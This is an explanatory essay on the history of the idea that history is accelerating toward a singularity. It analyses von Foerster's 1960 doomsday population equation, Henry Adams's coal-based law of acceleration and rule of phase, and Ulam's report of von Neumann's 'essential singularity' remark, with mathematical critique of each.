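# Origins of the Idea That History Is Accelerating Toward a Singularity

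## What acceleration and singularity mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes so rapid that human affairs as we know them end. The belief that history is accelerating toward such a point is older than the computer, and much of its development can be seen in three short texts. The American historian Henry Adams set out "A Law of Acceleration" in a chapter dated 1904. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation about accelerating progress with his fellow mathematician John von Neumann. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, published "The Coming Technological Singularity" in 1993.

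People who speak of a singularity may mean any of four things. Some mean only that a quantity keeps doubling at a steady pace. Others mean that each doubling takes less time than the last. Some mean a date past which nobody can predict anything, which is a claim about what forecasters know rather than about the size of any quantity. Others mean the moment when intelligence begins to improve itself, which the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

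None of these implies the others. Money in a savings account can double steadily and remain predictable. A war can make forecasts useless without anything having doubled beforehand. Self-improving intelligence might improve at a constant or increasing pace, or stall because of diminishing returns, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next. People can easily argue for one of the four and then conclude another, and the two kinds of growth are the easiest to confuse.

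### Steady doubling

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century, a little over a million after two centuries, and a little over a billion after three. It is finite at every date. No date is special, because the quantity grows by the same factor in every decade.

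On a chart with ordinary axes, however, the growth looks flat for a long time and then seems to bend suddenly upward. When the chart covers the first hundred years, the last decade, from 512 to 1,024, takes up half the height, while the first fifty years lie within about the bottom 3 percent. Extending the chart to two hundred years moves the bend a century to the right. The last decade again takes up half the height, and year 100, which was at the top of the first chart, is now about a thousandth of the way up, too low to distinguish from zero.

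So the bend appears wherever the chart stops, and charts of history generally stop at the present. Someone looking at such a curve in 1900 and someone looking at it in 2000 would both seem to be living at the turning point. Plotting the logarithm of the quantity, so that every doubling takes up the same height, turns the curve into a straight line with no bend. This matters when reading Adams's figures for coal output. Charts of historical milestones need even more caution because recency bias (the tendency to record recent events more fully than old ones) can produce a bend by itself.

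### Doubling that speeds up

In exponential growth the percentage rate stays fixed. Suppose instead that the rate rises with the quantity, because, say, more people means more inventors and better farming, which in turn supports more people. The simplest version makes the percentage rate proportional to N, the size of the population. Total growth per year is then proportional to N squared:

dN/dt = N²/C

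where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²) dN/dt = 1/C. The left-hand side is the rate at which 1/N shrinks, so the equation amounts to a plain statement: 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. Anything that falls by the same amount every year gets to zero on some definite date. Call that date T. Then 1/N = (T − t)/C, or

N = C/(T − t)

In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, N doubles each time the time remaining until T halves. If T is 100 years away and N starts at 1, N reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75, 8 at year 87.5 and 16 at year 93.75. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century because the infinite series 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... adds up to 100. An exponential curve with a constant doubling time of 50 years would only reach 4 by year 100.

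At T the formula divides by zero. A date like this, when a growth formula gives an infinite value and so stops describing anything real, is called a finite-time singularity. (Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", is a term from another branch of mathematics and has a different meaning there.) Hyperbolic growth has a finite-time singularity, but exponential growth does not, however fast it is. Anyone deriving such a date from a growth curve therefore has to show that the doubling time is shrinking fast enough.

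### The 1960 population equation

The period covered by one such forecast is now over. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated the date on which the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

Von Foerster and colleagues started by contrasting people with fruit flies. Crowding slows the growth of a fly population in a milk bottle, so biologists usually assume that the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population levels off. Creatures that can communicate, they argued, may do the opposite. They form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and then a larger population may live better and grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore let the growth rate per head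 rise with N raised to the power 1/k, and estimated k from the data. If k is exactly 1, the result is the squared rule above.

They collected 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out those that seemed merely to copy one another, and fitted the curve by least squares. The fit gave k = 0.990, give or take 0.009, which is very nearly the squared rule. The full formula is

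N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an error on the date of 5.5 years either way. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent, which is small for figures that reach back to the Roman Empire. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have got doomsday right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This sounds like a forecast closing in on the truth. But a narrowing error of this sort measures how tightly past data pin down the curve, on the assumption that the curve goes on applying. It is no evidence for the assumption.

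The table compares the formula's values with the real population. The dates for 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion come from an essay on the forecast by the mathematician Hart (2026, *News just in*).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

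For a long time after 1960, the formula underestimated the world's population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The formula's curve overtook the real population at about that time, and the gap then grew rapidly.

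The formula's growth rate had diverged from the actual rate much earlier. The formula sets yearly growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.9 percent in 1993 and 14 percent in 2020. By Hart's dates, the population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion. These equal doubling times are consistent with exponential growth, at an average of about 1.4 percent a year. The formula predicted 8 billion people in 2003. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) dates the weakening of the link between population size and growth rate to the mid-1960s, and the end of the formula's close fit to the late 1970s, earlier than MacEachern does.

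When the fit ended depends on how close a fit one requires. A population total is the accumulated result of all past growth, so it can stay near a curve for decades after growth has stopped following the rule behind the curve. Here, growth began to depart from the rule within about five years of publication, but by MacEachern's dating the total stayed fairly close to the curve for more than thirty. The growth rate is therefore a better first check on a claim of hyperbolic growth than the total.

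### What people said in November 2026

When the date arrived, the population was about 8.3 billion. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the estimate's margin of error, five and a half years either way, was too wide to justify naming a day. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a *Science* news report, The New York Times explained in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth.

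Cohen also criticized von Foerster for making no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but rather unfair to the paper, whose last page is mostly about that possibility. Von Foerster and colleagues called there for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a fixed level, and calculated that it would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since halved without a world authority running such a mechanism. Hart gives 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 and 16 now.

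The economist Javier Birchenall, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the episode in *Science* in October 2026. Slashdot quotes his verdict that the equation's failure is "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". But two thousand years is arguably a long time for circumstances to be exceptional, and the pattern may be older. TechSpot notes that the economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that faster-than-exponential growth could help explain population history over roughly a million years. Adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the association between population and growth rate. Those years are a small part of the record, but they weigh heavily in the result because their populations are by far the largest. The ancient figures are also uncertain, since they rest on thin archaeological evidence and on assumptions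 about how many people a given technology could feed. Population growth may well have been hyperbolic in the past, but that pattern ended when people in rich countries, and then in most others, began having smaller families.

Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, replied to Birchenall's review in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its larger argument was that projections from past data must fail for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. Rocha relies partly on conversations with von Foerster about the paper.

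Contemporary evidence supports some of this. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring. The paper's subtitle also makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it has. But the text fits a conditional warning better than a demonstration that extrapolation cannot work. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more. They gave no sign that they meant this extrapolation as a parody. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and still could not settle whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical parlour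 trick, because von Foerster "never broke character". The archive does show that he and his colleagues worked on the comedy, since an early plan had humanity "choke" to death and they changed the word to "squeezed".

### What the date marks

The formula does not give a meaningful population for the day itself. Demographers objected early on that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, and the formula's doubling time drops below nine months about a year and a half before the end, in the middle of 2025. Even one day before the end, when the formula gives some 62 trillion people, each would still have about two square metres, based on the paper's figure for the earth's land area. The next day the number is infinite. After that, the formula raises a negative number to the power 0.99, and the result is not a real number.

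The rule also fails in the distant past. When von Foerster and colleagues ran it backward to find the date of a lone "Adam," they got about 200 billion years ago, though the universe was estimated at the time to be 24 billion years old. This showed that the rule did not hold that far back, and the infinity at the other end should be read the same way. A finite-time singularity marks a date by which the rule must have stopped holding, though it may fail long before then, as this one did. What replaces the rule depends on the people, or whatever else is growing, and can't be read from the curve.

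Other methods can still make predictions past the point where one formula breaks down. Demographers made forecasts that extended beyond November 2026. Hart reports that the best current estimates have the world population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century and then probably falling.

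## Henry Adams's law of acceleration

Half a century before von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve to population, the American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) tried to find a rate of growth for history as a whole. Adams, the grandson and great-grandson of presidents, set out the idea in *The Education of Henry Adams*, an autobiography written in the third person. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Henry Adams*, he had 100 copies of a draft privately printed in 1907 and mailed them to friends whose judgment he trusted. A stroke in 1912 ended his revisions, and the Society published the book in September 1918, six months after his death.

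### Society as a comet

The theory begins one chapter before "A Law of Acceleration", in *A Dynamic Theory of History (1904)*, as Standard Ebooks' edition titles it. There, Adams defines progress as the development and economy of forces, and a force as anything that does work or helps to do it. His definition of force includes the sun, gunpowder and the Christian cross. He proposes that the forces of nature capture people, although people usually suppose the reverse. The forces attract the mind, which grows by responding to them.

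"A Law of Acceleration", in the 1918 text at Project Gutenberg, compares natural power's pull on society to gravity. Adams's favourite example was the comet of 1843, which sped up as it fell almost straight toward the sun, then swung around it and flew back out unharmed. He suggested that society is falling in the same way toward a growing mass of natural power. He used coal to measure how fast society was moving in the nineteenth century, and could then extend that rate into the past and the future.

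The attraction reinforces itself, because each force that people take up puts more forces within their reach. Von Foerster's equation rests on a similar idea, that growth raises the rate of growth. Adams might have arrived at hyperbolic growth if he had written his version as an equation, but he never did, and his figures for the nineteenth century all assume a constant doubling time.

### Coal and steamships

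Adams's central claim is that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. But he also estimated that better engines drew three to four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840. Together, these figures imply that tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 to 15 years.

Historical estimates of world coal output roughly support this. They generally show about a sixteenfold increase over those sixty years, at the bottom of Adams's range, so his ten-year doubling holds if engines became four times as efficient. Local figures could be quite different. A later edition of *The Coal Question*, by the economist W. S. Jevons, lists coal sales from Newcastle of 2.8 million tons for 1810, 5.6 million for 1840 and 10.5 million for 1861, according to the copy at Distant Reader. Sales therefore doubled in about 31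 years at first, then grew at a rate that would double them every 23 years. Newcastle was an old coal port and newer fields grew faster, so this is weak evidence against a world total. It does show growth speeding up, which Adams's own coal figures do not.

His second check uses ships. In 1905 anyone with a little money could buy passage on a ship with 30,000-horsepower engines. Halving that every ten years gives 15,000 for 1895, 7,500 for 1885, and eventually 234 for 1835. The arithmetic is correct (seven halvings divide by 128), but it only tests the rule if 234 is close to the power of a real steamer of 1835, and Adams did not name one. Even if the true figure was twice as large, though, the doubling time would rise only from 10 years to less than 12. The more serious limitation is that a big ship's horsepower measures how much power engineers could put in one hull, not how much society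 used.

The best-supported part of the law of acceleration describes exponential growth. Coal output accelerated in the everyday sense, since each decade added more tons than the last. But on a logarithmic chart, output over Adams's sixty years forms a straight line, with no turning point at 1900.

### Before 1800

To find acceleration in the stronger sense, in which doubling times get shorter, Adams had to show that growth was slower before the nineteenth century. He considered a doubling time of ten years safe back to 1820. For earlier years, he conceded, "the statistician failed", and one could assume any rate, such as a doubling every fifty or twenty-five years for the eighteenth century. He then applied the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". The acceleration in his law comes entirely from the difference between the measured rate after 1820 and the slower rate he guessed for the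 preceding centuries.

Adams's guess seems to have changed between printings. The 1907 draft apparently had speed doubling every 25 years before 1800. The 1918 text still allows 25 years but adds, "Or better, one might, for convenience, use the formula of squares". Yale Union's *In Comparison*, a film programme that reprints the chapter from the 1918 edition, has the same sentence. The preface to *The education of Henry Adams* (1918), signed by Henry Cabot Lodge, says the book prints the 1907 text with only the author's marginal corrections. The Society's editor also modernized the spelling and punctuation, but that is unlikely to have produced a new formula, so Adams probably made the change himself. By 1909 he was using squares in another essay.

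Under the formula of squares, the attraction of one century, multiplied by itself, gives the attraction of the next. Adams supplied no starting value, but he did say that the forces at work had grown a thousand times or more since 1800. If the rise was exactly a thousandfold, the value for 1800 has to be 1,000 and the value for 1900 a million. The rest follows:

| Year | Force under the formula of squares | Average doubling time over the century before |
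|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 32 | 40 years |
| 1800 | 1,000 | 20 years |
| 1900 | 1 million | 10 years |
| 2000 | 1 million million | 5 years |

This is much faster than exponential growth because the doubling time shrinks, but it has no finite-time singularity. The doubling time halves once a century, so each century contains twice as many doublings as the one before, always a finite number. Hyperbolic growth does reach a singularity in finite time, because its doubling time halves with every doubling. The older rule, with a constant doubling time of 25 years before 1800 and ten years after, never reaches infinity either.

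Both rules give strange results for the distant past. Doubling every 25 years from 1400 to 1800 multiplies force by about 65,000, far more than the thousandfold rise Adams claimed for the century of steam. The formula of squares gives too little growth. Worked back from the same figures, it gives a value of 1.5 for 1400 and values closer to 1 before that, so force rises by only about half from the first stone tools to the late Middle Ages. The formula also depends on the unit of measurement. Ten units of force square to a hundred, but if the unit is ten times as large, the same force counts as one, and squaring it produces no increase.

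The comet's motion comes closer to a singularity than either rule does. A body falling straight toward a point under inverse-square gravity would reach infinite speed in a finite time. But the sun is not a point, and the comet of 1843 missed it. Adams later put the comet's top speed at about 350 miles a second.

### Missing records

A historian who works backward from the present is exposed to recency bias. Adams's coal and horsepower figures are fairly safe from it, since people were already weighing coal and rating engines in 1840. His evidence for earlier centuries is a list of novelties such as gunpowder, the compass, clocks, spectacles and paper, and any such list gets shorter as records get scarcer. Sparse records are therefore poor evidence for his judgment that progress before 1400 was almost too slight to measure, and he himself wrote that what was gained "in the east or elsewhere,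 cannot be known".

Adams knew that records disappear, but he did not apply this idea to his own curve. In a later essay, he imagined an ape that could foresee the human age and would see it as a few meagre pages at the end of an enormous library, most of which had been lost.

Adams had a different problem with the Roman Empire, because its records are good and don't show a smooth acceleration. He wrote that no other four centuries before 1800 developed as much energy as Rome's did, yet the western empire then collapsed. He explained that Rome had developed too much energy too fast, and that any appearance of stoppage is an illusion. If every pause is an illusion, no evidence from before 1800 could count against the law. Recency bias may have made the early centuries look slow to him, but his method would have let him draw the same curve however they had looked.

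### The Rule of Phase

Adams took the idea further in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, which his brother Brooks published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams borrowed the essay's title from the work of Josiah Willard Gibbs, a Yale physicist who had worked out the conditions under which phases of matter, such as ice, water and steam, can exist together. Adams proposed that human thought is also a substance, and that it changes phase abruptly when its acceleration and volume reach a critical point.

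Adams tried the comet again but this time rejected it, arguing that by any measure society's force had doubled ten times over between 1800 and 1900, far outpacing the comet. He turned to electricity and to what he called its law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. His sample values are 6, 36 and 1,296, and the next would be about 1.7 million. Adams described this as "equivalent to a straight line to infinity", although the number is finite. The physics is also loose, because the electric law describes how force weakens with distance, and nothing in it makes a quantity square itself from one period to the next.

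To get dates, Adams applied the rule in reverse, so that each phase lasted the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, ran from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years. The Religious Phase before it would have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last the square root of 300, a little over 17 years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase (physicists then believed that a medium called the ether carried light) would follow and last a little over four years, so that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

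Adams was unsure when the Mechanical Phase had ended. He thought a physicist might put its close as early as 1870, when the dynamo came in, or might want to wait another fifty or a hundred years. Only the dates for 1900 and the final date of about 2025 in the last row are his. The same rule supplies the others:

| Mechanical Phase ends | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 1886 | 1890 |
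| 1900 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 1950 | 1969 | 1973 |
| 2000 | 2020 | about 2025 |

Adams called the difference negligible. The length of the last phase does stay close to four years in every row, but its end date moves by more than a century. With the 1870 date, thought would have reached its limit nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

A worse fault is that the answer changes with the unit, because the square root of a number of years is not a length of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. The Electric Phase then ends in 1905 and the Ethereal Phase about eight months later. If time is counted in decades, the two phases end around 1955 and 1978. The dates 1917 and 1921 depend on counting in years, and nothing about history favours the year over the month or the decade.

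The other fault is that the phases shrink toward one year rather than zero. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and so on. Any further phases would each last a little over a year, so they could continue forever without converging on any date. By contrast, phases that shrank by a fixed fraction, such as 300, 30, 3 and 0.3 years, would add up to 333 years and four months if continued without end, so a sequence starting in 1600 would converge on 1933. Adams ended his series in 1921 because he held that thought would then have reached its limit, not because the arithmetic required it.

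Adams also did not think that anything had to become infinite when the acceleration stopped. The current of thought might stop flowing, leaving a long stationary period like the one John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of water into vapor.

Adams's main date was 1921. He gave 2025 only in an aside about a longer Mechanical Phase, and neither date came from a hyperbola. Some modern readers have simplified this forecast. The Hudson Institute's *our singular century* describes his curve as a hyperbola, treats 2025 as his prediction and says that ChatGPT arrived a few years before that date.

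### How literally he meant it

Adams opened the acceleration chapter by warning that "images are not arguments, rarely even lead to proof". He said that any other formula would do as well as the formula of squares, and presented the 1909 essay as guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing". Scholars have disagreed ever since about how seriously to take these remarks.

William Jordy's *Henry Adams: Scientific Historian* (1952) shaped the usual view, in which Adams wanted a deterministic science of history and got the science wrong. Jordy was especially hard on his use of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the energy available for work keeps decreasing. Adams inferred that the products of history must also get worse, as though the last barrel from an oil well had to be poorer fuel than the first. Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, argues nearly the reverse,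 that Adams had accepted by 1900 that history moves by unpredictable breaks and used physics to describe a world without fixed laws. Burich cites a letter of March 1900 in which Adams, having found turning points in 1830, 1860 and 1890, wrote that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". Burich, not Adams, calls such a point a singularity. The dates are evenly spaced, so they give no mathematical reason to expect infinity next, and Burich allows that Adams may not have understood the mathematics.

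Hatch argues in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that Adams's physics fails as physics but partly succeeds as metaphor. He also shows that Adams was not alone in applying physics to humanity. In June 1900 the inventor Nikola Tesla published a magazine article that treated humanity as a moving mass, whose energy is half the mass times the square of its velocity. Tesla concluded that food, peace and work would increase human energy without any practical limit, whereas Adams thought the limit was approaching ever faster. Since they reached opposite forecasts from much the same mechanics, the mechanics probably does not determine the forecast.

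Brooks Adams, who knew Henry best, wrote that he loved paradox and sometimes carried the joke too far in the *Education*, but was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. The most plausible reading may be that Henry believed in the acceleration and in a coming break, but picked his formulas for convenience. He proposed a date for testing the law, which makes it hard to read as pure metaphor.

### The thirty-year test

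In the book's last chapter, dated 1905, Adams wrote that if his theory came close to measuring motion, "it would verify or disprove itself within thirty years". He wrote that if the acceleration continued at its rate since 1800, a mathematician in 1950 should be able to plot humanity's past and future path as accurately as that of a meteor stream.

Adams was bolder about what would follow. He predicted that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would think in complexities that earlier minds could not imagine. One more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind", which he expected to be human. He wrote of a "new American", the child of coal, chemical and electric power, and doubted that his own generation could teach such a person anything. He did not claim to know how the fall toward the sun would end. Society might swing round into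 a new equilibrium like the comet, burn up like a meteor, or reach its limits of growth like a vegetable.

Adams's rate of doubling every ten years implies an eightfold rise in useful power between 1905 and 1935. By the usual historical estimates, world energy use less than doubled over that period, so engines would have had to become more than four times as efficient. By 2005, his rate implies a 1,024-fold rise, while energy use grew roughly tenfold. Efficiency would have had to improve about a hundredfold, which is impossible for any engine that already turns more than 1 percent of its heat into work, as good steam engines did in 1905.

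Adams expected energy use to keep doubling every ten years for two reasons. Earlier thinkers, including Mill, had predicted a slowdown that didn't come, and the discovery of radium seemed to show that nature's supply of force was inexhaustible. He was partly right about the supply, since physicists did learn to release energy from the atom and ordinary fuel did not run out. But an ample supply does not make people keep doubling their use of it.

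## Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann were mathematicians who helped physicists release atomic energy. They had been friends for more than twenty years when von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, aged 53. The American Mathematical Society asked Ulam for an obituary, and one sentence in it contains the earliest well-known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history. Unlike Adams, Ulam gave no formulas or dates.

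### One sentence in an obituary

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with von Neumann that centered on the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, and that human affairs "as we know them" could not go on past that point.

Ulam did not say when the conversation took place, who took part or who came up with the phrase. In this passage he did not mention computers, give a rate of acceleration or offer evidence for it. He wrote only of an "appearance" of approaching something.

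Ulam's sentence about the singularity follows one about the value of mathematics. Von Neumann thought that mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards, and he once worried that civilization might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quotes him as saying, "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease". So the end of human affairs as we know them could include a change in what people care about, and need not mean a catastrophe. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark but not around the singularity sentence, which suggests that he worded that sentence himself.

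Ulam had settled on the wording of the singularity sentence by the end of 1957. On 30 December he sent a draft of the article to J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam said he had written it in haste and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January, "I would not change a word." Ulam still made some changes, such as replacing "powers of divination" with "powers of intuition" in the preceding paragraph. The Institute's archives hold the draft and the exchange between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). The singularity sentence is the same in the draft as in print, which rules out a late change by an editor. The draft does not show when the conversation took place, and Oppenheimer's praise for the article does not confirm Ulam's memory of it.

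Writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own statement from 1958, although he had died by then. Smith's *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* points out that Forbes did this. The Forbes version also drops the opening words about a conversation, which makes a topic of discussion look like von Neumann's assertion. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* adds a "working definition" of the Singularity that it credits to him without a source.

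More careful writers also tend to claim a little more than Ulam did. Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, an extract from Ananyo Bhattacharya's 2022 biography, credits von Neumann with coining the term while talking to Ulam. Smith calls the sentence a paraphrase of von Neumann. Either may be right, since Ulam's whole paragraph is about von Neumann's opinions. But Ulam was a mathematician too, and could have come up with the phrase himself when writing up the conversation.

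### Essential singularities and poles

The phrase "essential singularity" comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These numbers fill a plane rather than a line, so one can approach any point from infinitely many directions. An isolated singularity is a point where a function has no value, although the function is smooth everywhere nearby.

The simplest way for a function to break down is to go to infinity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pole (of a function)* defines a pole as an isolated singularity near which the function's size increases without bound. For example, 1/z has a pole at z = 0. The simplest form of hyperbolic growth, N = C/(T − t), goes to infinity at the date T, so its finite-time singularity is a pole.

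At an essential singularity, by contrast, the function has no limit, finite or infinite, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*. The lecture notes *Contour integration* give the example of e^(1/z) at zero, where e is about 2.718. Its behaviour depends on the direction of approach:

| Approaching zero from | Size of e^(1/z) at distance 0.1 | Size at distance 0.01 | What happens in the limit |
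|---|---|---|---|
| Positive numbers | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ | goes to infinity |
| Negative numbers | about 0.00005 | about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | goes to zero |
| Imaginary numbers | 1 | 1 | circles forever without settling |

Picard proved that a function takes every finite value, with at most one exception, infinitely many times in any region around an essential singularity, however small. For e^(1/z), the one value it never takes is zero.

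Taken literally, Ulam's phrase would mean that history, near some point, stops tending toward any particular state, not that technology grows to infinity. Even this analogy is imperfect, because time approaches a date from only one direction, and e^(1/z) shrinks smoothly to zero as z approaches zero through the negative numbers. Ulam did not propose any function, but sin(1/t), which also has an essential singularity at zero, might be a better picture of accelerating change. As t nears zero, it swings faster and faster, infinitely many times, but always stays between −1 and 1.

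On the next page of the obituary, Ulam used another term from complex analysis, writing that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. There is at most one such extension to a given larger connected region, so a small piece of the function determines the rest. In Ulam's comparison, von Neumann treats the known past as the small piece and works out the future from it.

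Ulam didn't put the two terms together to conclude that forecasts extend the past until they reach a singularity, where they have to stop. The mathematics only half supports that conclusion, because continuation in the complex plane can go around an isolated singularity and carry on beyond it. Mathematicians call a barrier that no continuation can cross a natural boundary.

Ulam's draft suggests that he chose his terms with care, since he replaced "analytic prolongation" with the standard English term, "analytic continuation". But a paragraph about von Neumann's sense of humor separates the singularity from the continuation, and there Ulam says that von Neumann made ironical comments on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation". "Essential singularity" was probably a figure of speech of this sort, since it refers to no function or variable. Both men knew that the term meant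 something odder than growth to infinity, which may have been part of its appeal, but it can't support any calculation.

Ulam also reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of historical events, possibly because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of strategy. Extrapolating from the catastrophes of 1914 to 1945 may also have misled him.

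### "Can We Survive Technology?"

The best guide to von Neumann's own views on accelerating technology is an essay he published in Fortune in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, under the title "The Fabulous Future". Ellenberg (2025) points out in *Americans to Celebrate* that von Neumann's essay was much gloomier than the others.

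Von Neumann began his argument in *Can We Survive Technology?* with the industrial revolution, which had provided cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective. He thought people had mostly used these improvements to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Armies, companies and states had therefore grown to cover more of the earth.

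Von Neumann argued that this kind of growth needs room. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was enough room for expansion to absorb the tensions that technology created, but now, he wrote, "we are running out of room." By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and nuclear weapons would soon leave every existing nation as exposed as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900. He attributed the limit to the size of the earth and its division into separate states, and said explicitly that it was not a limit on technological progress itself.

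Von Neumann expected the next few decades to make things worse. Energy might become free, automation would spread, and governments would probably learn to alter the climate. Climate control worried him especially because an intervention in the Arctic could change the weather in temperate countries, which would tie each nation's affairs to those of every other. Climate control could also be used as a weapon.

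Von Neumann then considered and rejected a ban on the dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and that the attempt to keep military science secret had shown that any such separation lasts only briefly, perhaps five years. A ban would also have to be worldwide, but an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made it necessary. He added that people would not accept such restraint unless the disasters they feared had already happened.

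Von Neumann thought ending war would be a better solution, but he doubted that revulsion against it would last, since the revulsion that followed the war of 1914–1918 had faded within twenty years. He instead relied on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political forms that he did not specify, a modest response to a danger he had just described as global. His argument against bans is weaker for narrow technologies than for technology as a whole, because a restriction can be useful without being complete or permanent. He allowed that even a few years' delay might matter in military secrecy, but thought that safety would require a lasting separation.

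### Three readings

Of the possible subjects of the conversation with Ulam, a crisis of technology and politics best fits the essay. Both the essay and Ulam's sentence describe accelerating technology and familiar arrangements that cannot last. In the essay, these arrangements are nation-states and the geography they depend on, which von Neumann saw as in "total conflict" with the new technology. According to Literary Hub, he also remarked half seriously soon after Hiroshima that supernovae were advanced civilizations that had failed to live together and had achieved "togetherness by cosmic suicide".

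The essay doesn't exactly match Ulam's report. Von Neumann did not use the word "singularity" in it, and he ended by saying that humanity seems to have an inborn ability to come through such tests, after varying amounts of trouble. The 1955 essay is also only indirect evidence of what the two men discussed, because their conversation is undated and von Neumann and his friends talked for hours about all sorts of things.

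Others have taken the sentence to describe a limit on prediction. In *The doomsday calculation*, Poundstone (2019) calls the singularity in this original sense "the ultimate black swan event", which nobody could predict from anything that came before, and suggests that it could be another name for doomsday. But his quotation omits the words "as we know them", which leave open the possibility that human affairs may continue in an unfamiliar form. Ulam was also describing something that people could apparently see coming, even if they could not predict what would follow it.

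The essay gives this reading some support. Von Neumann wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end, and that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology are wrong. His own guess that energy might be free within a few decades was wrong too. But he presented this unpredictability as a lesson from all past experience, so it cannot mark out one future date as special. He also expected science soon to be able to predict in detail the effects of deliberate changes to the climate, though their political consequences would remain hard to foresee.

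The idea that the two men were discussing thinking machines has to rely on other evidence, of which there is a fair amount. The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021) reports that one night in 1945 an exhausted von Neumann told his wife Klari that the computer would one day be even more important than the atomic energy he was helping to develop, and potentially more dangerous. Konstantin Kakaes, describing the same period, quotes von Neumann on "a monster whose influence is going to change history" and reports Klari as saying that computers scared him most. Her first-hand recollection shows that he feared computers, but not that he feared they would become more intelligent than people.

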